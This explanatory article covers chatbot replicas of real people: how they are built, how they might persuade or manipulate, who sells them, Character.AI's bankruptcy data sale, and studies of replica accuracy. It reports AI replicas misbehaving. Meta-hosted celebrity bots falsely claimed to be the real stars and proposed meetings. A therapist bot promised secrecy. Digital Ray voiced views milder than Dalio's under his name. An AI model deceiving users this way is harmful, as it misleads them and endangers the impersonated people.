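# Chatbot replicas of real people and their power to persuade

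## What is a chatbot replica of a real person, and how could it influence people?

A chatbot replica is a computer program that imitates a particular real person, living or dead, in conversation. That person is called the replica's source person. Most replicas use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, along with material that steers the model towards the source person's opinions and manner. Users type or speak to the replica, and it answers in the first person, sometimes in a copy of the source person's voice. Influencers sell conversations with replicas of themselves, executives make theirs available to staff, and families commission replicas of the dead.

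In November 2025 a reporter for Fortune (2025) spent an hour with "Digital Ray", a chatbot replica of himself that Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, had just opened to testers. Asked whether AI shares were in a bubble, the replica put the chance of a meaningful correction by the end of 2026 at 65 to 75 per cent. Dalio has repeatedly warned of a government debt crisis, but the replica then said politicians would avert one. When the reporter cited Dalio's warnings, the replica, still speaking as "I", maintained that a crisis was "certainly not inevitable".

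Nobody tricked the reporter, who knew that Digital Ray was a chatbot. Dalio had approved it and rates it "about 80% as good" as talking to him, and it declined to give stock tips. But someone who came for Dalio's view of the debt would have left with a more optimistic view than his, presented under his name.

### What counts as a replica

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one that imitates a specific individual, produces new behaviour instead of replaying old behaviour, and interacts with people. Several later papers build on this definition. A Sherlock Holmes chatbot produces new behaviour and interacts with people, but Holmes never existed, so it cannot misreport a real person's views. A general assistant may have a personality, but not that of a particular person. A deepfake video portrays a real person but cannot interact with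 viewers. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe deepfakes as a static, precomputed set of behaviours, so every viewer sees the same clip and it cannot respond to objections.

Personalised assistants are easy to confuse with replicas. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, call an agent personalised if it adapts to its user, and personal if it replicates its user's voice and reasoning. An assistant that has learned its owner's taste in restaurants is personalised, while a program that answers email as its owner would is a replica. The vocabulary elsewhere is inconsistent. "AI clone", "digital duplicate", "digital version" and "generative ghost" all mean roughly the same thing, and "digital twin" was an engineering term long before anyone applied it to people.

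Builders can make a chatbot resemble a real person in a few ways, which they often combine. A persona prompt gives the model written instructions on whom to speak as and how. Retrieval looks up passages from the person's writings, talks or messages and gives them to the model as it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own words. None of these methods guarantees a good likeness, and the term "replica" covers poor likenesses too.

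### Who is copied, who agreed and who gains

The source person may be a celebrity. In October 2026, the OnlyFans performer Lily Phillips launched a $9.99 AI twin for explicit chats, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026). The source may also be an expert, like Dalio, or an employer. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained a writing assistant on his interviews and internal communications, liked how well it captured his thinking, and let it talk to his employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Some replicas are of relatives. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, describes a mother whose 15-year-old son could ask her replica for advice while she was away, and CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased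 loved ones* covers startups that simulate the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings. Users can also talk to replicas of themselves. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) considers such self-clones for mental health support and warns that a clone that mirrors a person's negative self-talk could worsen it.

Designers may not want a replica of a politician or historical figure to be faithful. When Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, asked a replica of Heinrich Himmler, who headed the SS, what the Holocaust was, the replica called it "a tragic and devastating event in our history". As with Digital Ray on the debt, the replica's opinion was milder than the original's, though here the gap is grotesque. Propagandists would have the opposite aim, and *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) lists the political resurrection of martyrs among the malicious uses.

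Kozlovski sorts replicas by whether the source person is alive and whether that person consented. For discussing influence, the most useful definition counts a replica as authorised if the source person agreed to it or, if that person is dead, their heirs did. Any other replica is unauthorised. A replica that a widow commissions of her husband is therefore authorised, though Kozlovski would still class it as made without consent because the husband himself never agreed.

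A person who consents to a replica can still lose control of it later. According to The Conversation, the influencer Caryn Marjorie released CarynAI in 2023 at a dollar a minute, and fans spent $70,000 in the first week. The chatbot began engaging in sexual role-play, which horrified Marjorie. She sold the rights to a second company while the first kept its own version running, then ended the project in early 2024. *Everything to everyone, all at once* (2025), an article in the journal *New Media & Society*, compares CarynAI to *Rhythm 0*, the 1974 performance in which the artist Marina Abramović stood passive for six hours and let the audience use a table of objects on her as they pleased. It describes both as self-objectification, in which the women offered themselves as objects for others to use.

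Who gains from the conversation matters for influence because it determines what the replica's operator wants the user to do. A service that bills by the minute earns more when a fan keeps talking. An employer may want the user to agree. The travelling mother presumably wants her son to be all right. The same technique, with the same degree of consent, can therefore serve different ends, and the user often cannot tell which.

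### Two meanings of "at scale"

People who worry about replicas "at scale" may mean one replica that holds many conversations at once. Allaire's replica can meet each of his more than 1,000 employees, which he cannot do himself. Marjorie first wanted CarynAI to help with the nearly 300,000 messages that, on Kozlovski's account, fans sent her every day. At ten seconds a reply, answering one day's messages would take her almost five weeks without sleep. McIlroy-Young and colleagues called this use a force multiplier and foresaw many people having a "private audience" with one person at the same time. A small effect per conversation could then add up, but only across people who are exposed to the replica, meaning that they have a conversation with it at all.

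The phrase can also mean that copying becomes cheap, so that anyone can have a replica or be the subject of one. Dara Ladjevardian, who founded the replica company Delphi, first made a replica of his grandfather. In *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that a later replica, of the product designer Tony Fadell, cost 10,000 times less. When Delphi launched its service, VentureBeat reported that it could make a replica from as few as four documents. This sense may turn out to be more important for influence, because few listeners trust any given celebrity very much, but nearly everyone trusts somebody, and cheap copying lets a persuader pick a messenger to suit the listener.

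### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. During the Sequoia podcast, Ladjevardian called an authorised replica of Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentioned having only 15 minutes a day for exercise. The replica replied that 15 minutes is plenty with enough effort, and suggested push-ups, reverse lunges and leg raises. Many users would pay for this kind of persuasion. If the replica also cited good evidence that short sessions improve health, it would be using rational persuasion, which works by giving people facts and reasons they can check.

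If the replica kept a user exercising by sneering at his stomach, that would be manipulation, which is influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a human fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also resorts to body shaming. If the replica falsely told the user that the real Schwarzenegger had read his training log and was disappointed, that would be deception, which the paper treats as the special case of manipulation that instils a false belief. That lie wouldn't work for a general assistant, because it depends on a source person whose disappointment the user would mind.

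The boundaries are less firm than the examples suggest. Many philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional, and it's unclear what a language model intends, if anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying outputs. They count a message as manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making, but they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

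In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often a chatbot used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well those tactics worked. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, counting how often a Google model used the tactics and separately measuring how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

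### Early warnings, and four routes of influence

In 2023, before most of the current products existed, a team at the University of British Columbia presented 20 people with eight speculative scenarios about AI clones. In The Conversation, the researchers described three fears that participants raised. Two concern the source person. "Doppelgänger-phobia" is the dread of the clone and of its misuse, and "identity fragmentation" is the loss of one's sense of being a single, unique person. The third, "living memories", is that people who talk to a clone of someone they know might grow too attached to it or come away with a false picture of the original. A follow-up study, *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025), interviewed 32 social media users and let some of them chat with a clone of a friend. It found that people tended to behave more like their own clones to stay consistent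 with them. Both studies record attitudes, mostly towards imagined products, and don't measure whether a replica changed anyone's mind about anything else.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) defined AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system changes what its users believe, and chose not to require intent. They observed that a celebrity advertisement gives everybody the same message, while a virtual romantic partner can tailor its message to one user. It might ask what the user thought of last night's election debate, then steer the chat to cast doubt on one candidate. Persuasion is covert when the message is slipped into a conversation ostensibly about something else, and overt when the conversation is openly about the disputed matter. Burtell and Woodside's virtual partner was not based on a real person. A replica can combine a celebrity's name with messages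 tailored to each user, which is a good reason to study replicas separately.

Burtell and Woodside also drew on 1953 work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who traced persuasion to the communicator, the content, the audience and how long the response lasts. A replica's influence could similarly be divided into four routes.

Argument is the simplest of these. The replica offers facts and reasons that would be just as good coming from anyone. Borrowed identity is whatever the source person's name, face or voice adds. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch et al., 2026) describes one way this could work: when listeners recognize a voice, they recall what they know, expect and feel about the speaker. Ladjevardian told Net Influencer that a replica gave him no information he couldn't have found elsewhere, but that people more readily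 adopt what they hear from someone they trust. He is selling the product, so this is a hypothesis, not evidence. Borrowed identity also explains the unease about replicas of the dead. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a system built for fidelity to a dead person as "optimized to be hard to disbelieve".

Tailoring means adapting the message to what is known about the user, such as age, politics, personality or past chats. Relationship means the trust and attachment that build up over repeated conversations. If the replica is of a public figure, some of that trust and attachment may exist before the first message, because many fans already have a one-sided bond with the person, called a parasocial relationship.

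Experimenters can test these routes separately, at least in principle. To isolate borrowed identity, they would give two groups the same chatbot with the same facts, but label one chat with Dalio's name and the other "investment assistant". To isolate tailoring, they would give the model the profiles of only half the users. To test the effect of relationship, they would compare a first conversation with one a month later. But a persona prompt changes the wording as well as the label, so comparing Digital Ray with an ordinary assistant would mix the effect of identity with the effect of argument. The effects of the three routes also may not simply add up. A familiar name might matter a great deal at first and hardly at all after a month of daily chats, or the reverse.

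### Reading the numbers

In a made-up experiment, two groups of 500 people rate the claim that the government will avoid a debt crisis, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and both groups start at an average of 50. One group discusses the debt with a replica and ends at 58. The other has a neutral conversation about cooking and ends at 52, because answers drift a little when people are asked the same question twice. The replica's effect is the difference between the two final averages, 58 − 52 = 6 points, rather than the full 8 points that the replica group moved.

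To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 6-point effect is 6/25 = 0.24 standard deviations. A gap of 0.36 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 also comes to 0.24. This shift is modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the replica group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

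Some studies report the share of people who agree instead of the average rating. In the same experiment, about 53 per cent of the cooking group and 62.5 per cent of the replica group would score above the midpoint, a gap of more than 9 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point effect is about 3 points either way, but with 50 in each it is nearly 10, which is too wide to rule out that the replica had no effect.

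Finally, the size of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group flipped over information cards that themselves favoured one side. The results therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and a 6-point effect there would be more impressive than a 6-point effect measured against a group that chatted about cooking.

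## Who offers replicas, and who uses them?

There seems to be no public count of chatbot replicas or of the people who talk to them. Companies release the figures that suit them, and these can't be added together because they use different units, such as conversations per day, interactions or monthly users. Many of the figures also include chatbots that don't imitate real people. It is easier to find out how the services work, including what goes into a replica, who approves it and who pays. Payment deserves the most attention because it determines which conversations the operator wants more of.

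### Experts and creators

Delphi, the San Francisco company that hosts the Schwarzenegger replica, sells mainly to people who already have an audience. Its customers include the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky, the sex therapist Vanessa Marin and the motivational speaker Brian Tracy. A customer uploads articles, podcasts and social media posts, adjusts settings such as how chatty the replica should be, and then lets users type to it or call it. In June 2025, according to McCracken's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, a free account allowed 100,000 words of training material and text chat only. Paid accounts cost $79, $399 or $2,499 a month, and the more expensive ones offered more training material, voice and video calls, analytics and help with setup. Paying customers could charge users for sessions and keep at least 85 per cent of the proceeds.

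So the source person pays Delphi and decides how much users get for free before a paywall appears. Greg Buzek, who runs a research firm for the retail industry, charges $30 a month for his replica, according to The Straits Times. A creator who charged the same on Delphi and kept 85 per cent would get $25.50 from each subscriber, and would need 16 subscribers to cover the $399 plan or 98 to cover the $2,499 one. The need for subscribers gives creators a reason to make the free chat good, and perhaps also to keep their best advice for paying users.

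Replicas can benefit the people they're based on even if the chats earn no money. Jess Lee, a partner at Sequoia, which led Delphi's $16 million funding round in 2025, told McCracken that replicas can bolster a business by upselling the creator's products. A replica that recommends its source person's course is giving advice and selling at the same time. Rachitsky also uses analytics on the questions people ask to see what interests them and plan what he writes.

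Users mostly come for advice. McCracken asked Rachitsky's replica, Lennybot, how a start-up with little cash can hire good people, and got tips that seemed solid, with links to the real Rachitsky's newsletter and podcasts. The Straits Times' writer told Lennybot about an imaginary company selling peanut brittle for children, and got the reply that the real customers were the parents. McCracken also tried a replica of himself, trained on more than 5,000 of his articles, podcasts and posts, and found that much of what he had written about old gadgets was of little use. He thought this helped explain why the experts on Delphi tend to cover subjects that date slowly, "from leadership to sex".

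Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times, which gives no independent source for the number. Rachitsky has been an adviser to Delphi since 2025. Even if every conversation were with a different subscriber, a year's worth would reach only about 3 per cent of his newsletter's 1.2 million subscribers. Delphi told McCracken that it was earning money from its cut of creators' sales but would not say how much.

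The makers' first argument for replicas is that they widen access. Matthew Hussey, a relationship coach with a Delphi replica, said that more people want to ask him questions than he could answer in ten lifetimes. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, used to send people who couldn't afford her fee to her podcast and her book, and now points them to her replica as well. The replica can be worse than Cohn and still be worth having, as long as it helps more than the podcast, which can't respond to anyone's particular problem. Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* reports that James Doty, a neurosurgeon who made a replica of himself as a mental health companion, went further and argued that most people don't need a therapist, only "somebody they trust or feel comfortable with". That may be true, but filling that role is a lot to expect of a chatbot.

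The case for replicas also rests on consent and control. To stop people from replicating someone else, Delphi makes new customers upload photos of themselves holding an ID, which its staff check by hand. The source person can then raise a "strictness" setting to keep the replica to subjects in its training material, and can write a stock reply for questions they want to avoid. When McCracken asked the replica of the physician Mark Hyman about his own health, it told him to see a healthcare provider. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, told Science News Explores that such controls can never be complete, because generative AI is inherently unpredictable and users can find ways around its restrictions. Limiting subjects also wouldn't have stopped Digital Ray from being more optimistic about the debt than Dalio is, since debt is what people would ask Dalio about.

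Delphi makes one exception to its ID rule. It has built replicas of Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein and Joan of Arc.

### Bosses and professors

Jeremy Allaire built his replica with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and offers it to Circle's employees so they can test ideas before bringing them to him. Nobody pays for these conversations, but the company gains if they save Allaire time or persuade his staff to think as he does.

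The author of a business plan can ignore criticism from an expert's replica, such as Lennybot, but an employee whose idea is criticized by a replica of their boss, such as Allaire's, may reasonably take this as a forecast of what the boss will say, and drop the idea. If the forecast is wrong, Allaire may never find out, because he won't hear the idea. The replica could therefore influence employees without persuading them that their ideas are bad.

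Harvard Business School uses replicas of its professors in Foundry, an online boot camp for founders that it launched in April 2026. Students can bring the replicas into a group chat to advise on a start-up idea, or practise a pitch on a video version that asks follow-up questions. Elise Bates, who manages the programme, said the replicas give students "low-stakes reps" before they face a real investor. The start-up Sensay plans to make replicas of departing employees, so that a company can consult the replicas after the employees leave. Those employees would no longer be there to notice mistakes, and the company would have little reason to ask them.

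Demand for replicas is uneven. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 Harvard students a year and has limited office hours, offered them meetings with his replica. "That didn't go very well," he told The Straits Times. "They actually want to meet me." Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, trained a replica on about two million of his own words and thought the result was like magic, but had a similar experience. These are only anecdotes, but people are probably more willing to accept a replica in place of a book than in place of a person. Shipley's students thought they might get to talk to him, while Cohn's prospective clients weren't going to have that chance with Cohn.

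### Paid intimacy

Caryn Marjorie said she uploaded more than 2,000 hours of her content to make CarynAI, which fans reached through the messaging app Telegram. At a dollar a minute, the $70,000 they spent in the first week would have bought nearly 1,170 hours of conversation, or an average of seven fans chatting at any moment. The Conversation gives no source for the revenue figure, which most likely came from the business itself.

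CarynAI cost a dollar a minute, whatever it talked about. Fans confided their innermost thoughts to it. The researchers who tried it found that it started sexual conversations as well as playing along with them. The evidence that the per-minute price caused this behavior is weak. The second company, BanterAI, aimed for a version that was more friendly than romantic, but users still became sexually aggressive towards it.

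A flat fee like Buzek's instead gives the operator more reason to keep subscribers than to prolong their chats. Each answer uses computing power, so a subscriber who asks one question a week is more profitable than one who chats all night, if both renew. The operator may also want to sell extras. Lily Phillips's $9.99 replica offers photos, videos and live video calls as well as chats, according to IBTimes UK.

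In November 2026 another adult performer, Lana Rhoades, announced a replica at $13.99 on the companion service Candy AI. Rhoades had stopped performing, and International Business Times UK's *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To Continue Career* (2026) presents the replica as a way to keep earning from explicit material without physically taking part in it. For an adult performer, this is a bigger benefit than saving time on email. Marjorie, by contrast, hoped CarynAI would offer her followers emotional support and never meant it to be explicit, according to Science News Explores.

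### Celebrities on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, lets people make replicas with its AI Studio, which The Conversation describes as a way for creators to extend their presence through a chatbot. In September 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, presented a version with a realistic face and voice, and the influencer Don Allen Stevenson III demonstrated one he had trained on how he responds to his audience. "I have control over what and how it communicates," Stevenson wrote afterwards. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it benefits when a replica keeps people on its apps, even if nobody pays to talk to it.

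In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that the same platforms carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots that imitated celebrities without their permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. KSL published the full investigation as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Users had made many of the bots with a Meta chatbot-building tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" Taylor Swift bots and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton.

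During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers, routinely made sexual advances, and often suggested meeting in person. The employee's Swift bots invited the tester to the singer's Nashville home and her tour bus. When told that he was single, one of them proposed a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult stars produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. Users had also been able to publish chatbots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old actor.

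Meta's counters showed more than 10 million interactions with the employee's chatbots. That total covers everything she had made, including a dominatrix and a "Roman Empire Simulator", and one user could account for many interactions. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many people talked to a Taylor Swift replica.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company's tools should not have created intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie pictures on Meta's failure to enforce its policies. Meta's rules forbid "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity chatbots were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label. Stone also said the employee had made her bots for product testing, which is hard to reconcile with the size of their audience. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, labelled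 and unlabelled, shortly before the story came out, and Stone declined to comment on the removals.

The parody defence also seems weak because a label above a chat is of limited use if the chatbot says that it really is Taylor Swift and would like to meet. If users believe it, the harm isn't limited to them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, pointed out that stalkers already threaten stars, and that a chatbot with a star's face and words could encourage them. Swift, unlike Stevenson, could not adjust her replicas if they misbehaved, and may not have known that they existed.

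### Character.AI, and who inherits the chats

On Character.AI, anyone can write a character with its own personality and publish it for others to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Characters may be invented or based on real people, and creating an invented one requires nothing like Delphi's ID check. State attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the service had more than 20 million monthly users and that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Both figures cover every kind of character, and the share of users who talk to replicas of real people is unknown.

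This enormous audience did not make the company profitable. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that cites high costs, potential liabilities from litigation and regulators' attention as the causes. Families had sued over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers who used the service. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports from the bankruptcy papers that the company had made its product worse for users and was still losing money.

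The bankruptcy also put the users' chats up for sale. People had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They may have believed, with some reason, that this was confidential. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". In its privacy policy, the company told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

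On 14 November, Character.AI chose its first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company that offered $10 million in cash. The signed contract, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, called for a court order that would let the chats move to the buyer without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that. Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the bidder on condition that the company name the backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

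The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 23 November. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the chats without telling anyone, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and in some cases with a risk score that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Depending on why the company flagged them, an owner might use those scores to protect vulnerable users or, if irresponsible, to find them. The states asked the court to reject the terms and the bidder, and argued that any sale must exclude children's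 chats and other sensitive data.

They got part of this. Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said on 2 December that the buyer would not get the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The buyer would get everyone else's accounts, characters and chat histories. Character.ai denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running and users need their histories to carry on where they left off.

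In October, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the company would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared, and many users would have been sorry to lose characters they had talked to for years. But the new owner will get whatever those users confided to the old one. That information is more useful to anyone who wants to persuade them than their age or politics, and it comes with a character they already like. In the announcement, Smirks and Pangs commits to "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't mention deletion or resale, the two points that worried the states most.

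The exclusion of minors may also be narrower than it sounds. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the states objected to the sale of any chats that users had written as minors. A 19-year-old who told a character about an eating disorder at 16 no longer has an under-18 account, and the announcement doesn't say what will happen to that conversation. The company also can't easily exclude children who gave a false age when they signed up. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to hand over the platform at the end of that month.

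## How closely can a machine imitate a particular person?

Ray Dalio rates Digital Ray "about 80% as good" as talking to him, but it's hard to know whether he means that it gives the answers he would give or that it seems like him to the people who talk to it. *Identity from the Outside* separates these two kinds of likeness: matching someone's answers to a questionnaire, and fooling judges who know that person. Researchers have tested replicas for both, and a replica can easily do one without the other.

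### What each building method captures

A persona prompt relies on what the language model learned in training, which includes a lot about celebrities. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate 226 public figures on a ten-item personality questionnaire. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.87 with the average ratings of 600 people, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The human raters presumably knew most of these figures from the media, which was also the model's source, so the model had learned the figures' public image, which may or may not be accurate.

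The prompt has to supply everything about a private person, and the model's usual manner tends to show through. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to copy. The replies were still too polished and, above all, too enthusiastic.

Retrieval lets a replica draw on facts and opinions that the source person has put in writing. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages and found that retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. But retrieval can't find what nobody wrote down. Wellyanto and colleagues, who built a replica of their lead author, found that basic facts about his life rarely appeared in his chats, probably because his friends already knew them, so he wrote a 2,400-word autobiography to fill the gap. Retrieval can also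 bring up irrelevant material, and some of the models that Shi and colleagues tested inserted a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

Fine-tuning imitates style better than retrieval does. When Guo and colleagues asked about films, their fine-tuned model replied briefly and casually that it was into mysteries and sci-fi, much as the volunteer might have texted it. The retrieval model named *The Lord of the Rings* and phrased its answer more blandly. But a fine-tuned model learns what a person wrote without learning what prompted it. People's messages often respond to events outside the chat, such as a late train, and the fine-tuned models in *IMPersona* sometimes changed the subject, or their opinion, for no visible reason.

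More data helps, but by less and less. A small open model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 examples of a person's messages did about as well as the best prompted model, and 4,000 examples made it clearly better. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages improved their replica up to about eight years' worth and then made it slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed. (They measured this by comparing the replica's wording with the volunteer's, without human judges.)

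A replica's manner also depends on who the person's messages were written to. An early version of the replica of Wellyanto and colleagues' lead author used only his WhatsApp messages, where he talked to his family, and was polite and reserved. Another used only his messages on the dating app Tinder and was aggressively flirty. Each was arguably a good likeness of him in one kind of relationship.

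A language model writes the replica's words, a separate speech model reads them aloud in a voice copied from recordings, and in a video call another model moves the lips of a likeness to match. Copying a voice or face takes far less material than copying a person's opinions. In 2023, Microsoft researchers copied voices from three-second recordings. A cloned voice makes the replica easier to recognize but doesn't make what it says more accurate.

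*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every chatbot replica of a person as "by design a lossy representation" that only has to be close enough to be useful. How close the replicas are depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

### Predicting a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since rerun it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The researchers gave each transcript to the language model, told it to imitate that person, and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. It chose the same answer as the person 69.4 per cent of the time, or 72.8 per cent when it was also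 given the person's answers to other survey questions.

Someone who knew nothing about the participants could get 59.3 per cent of the answers right by always choosing the most common one. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so a copy that scored 100 per cent would be more consistent than the person it imitated. Given the interview, the model scored halfway between 59.3 and 79.5 per cent. Given both the interview and the surveys, it scored two-thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher.

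An earlier version of the study reported a now-famous figure of 85 per cent, which people often misread. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* took it to mean that people's answers and their replicas' answers were 85 per cent identical. *Identity from the Outside* points out that it was the replica's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. The same calculation on the current figures gives 87 per cent (69.4/79.5), but always choosing the most common answer, without imitating anyone, would give 75 per cent (59.3/79.5).

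When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each two-hour interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the interviews didn't help the model predict what people would do in games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. Its predictions were no closer than if it had used the group's average for everyone. Interviews may therefore be a better guide to people's opinions than to their behaviour.

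Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices, which took each person about 2.4 hours. They repeated some of the questions later, and people's two sets of answers agreed 81.7 per cent of the time on average. The "digital twins" built from the remaining answers scored about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the human figure, which is similar to the well-known 85 per cent result for replicas based on interviews.

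Many of the same researchers then tested the twins in 19 new studies, with much worse results (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*). They invited the participants back, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as people's willingness to share a particular article or their attitude to algorithms in hiring. Each twin answered the same questions as the person it imitated. For comparison, the researchers also tested random answers, the model's answers with no personal information, and its answers when given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and party.

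| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 seems good, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The two differ because they measure different things. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. A model can therefore score well by giving everybody a typical answer. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each outcome separately, so it is high only if the people who gave high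 answers have twins who also gave high answers.

Suppose four people rate their trust in hiring algorithms as 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 7. A model that answers 4 for all of them is off by half a point on average, for an accuracy of 0.92, but its correlation counts as 0 because it gives everyone the same answer. A model that answers 5, 6, 6 and 7 has a perfect correlation of 1 but an accuracy of 0.67, because it is always two points too high. The real twins were more like the first model. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with a correlation of 0.20 would put two random people in the right order about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

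The study's preprint, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reports that changing the model didn't help much. The main results used GPT-4.1. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

Park and colleagues' current results are far better. Their replicas built from both interviews and surveys reached a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. They used Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any Peng and colleagues tried, but their questions were probably easier too. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, yet the transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about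 things that the original questionnaires had hardly touched. A replica will probably do best on subjects its source person has discussed at length, but users can ask it about any subject.

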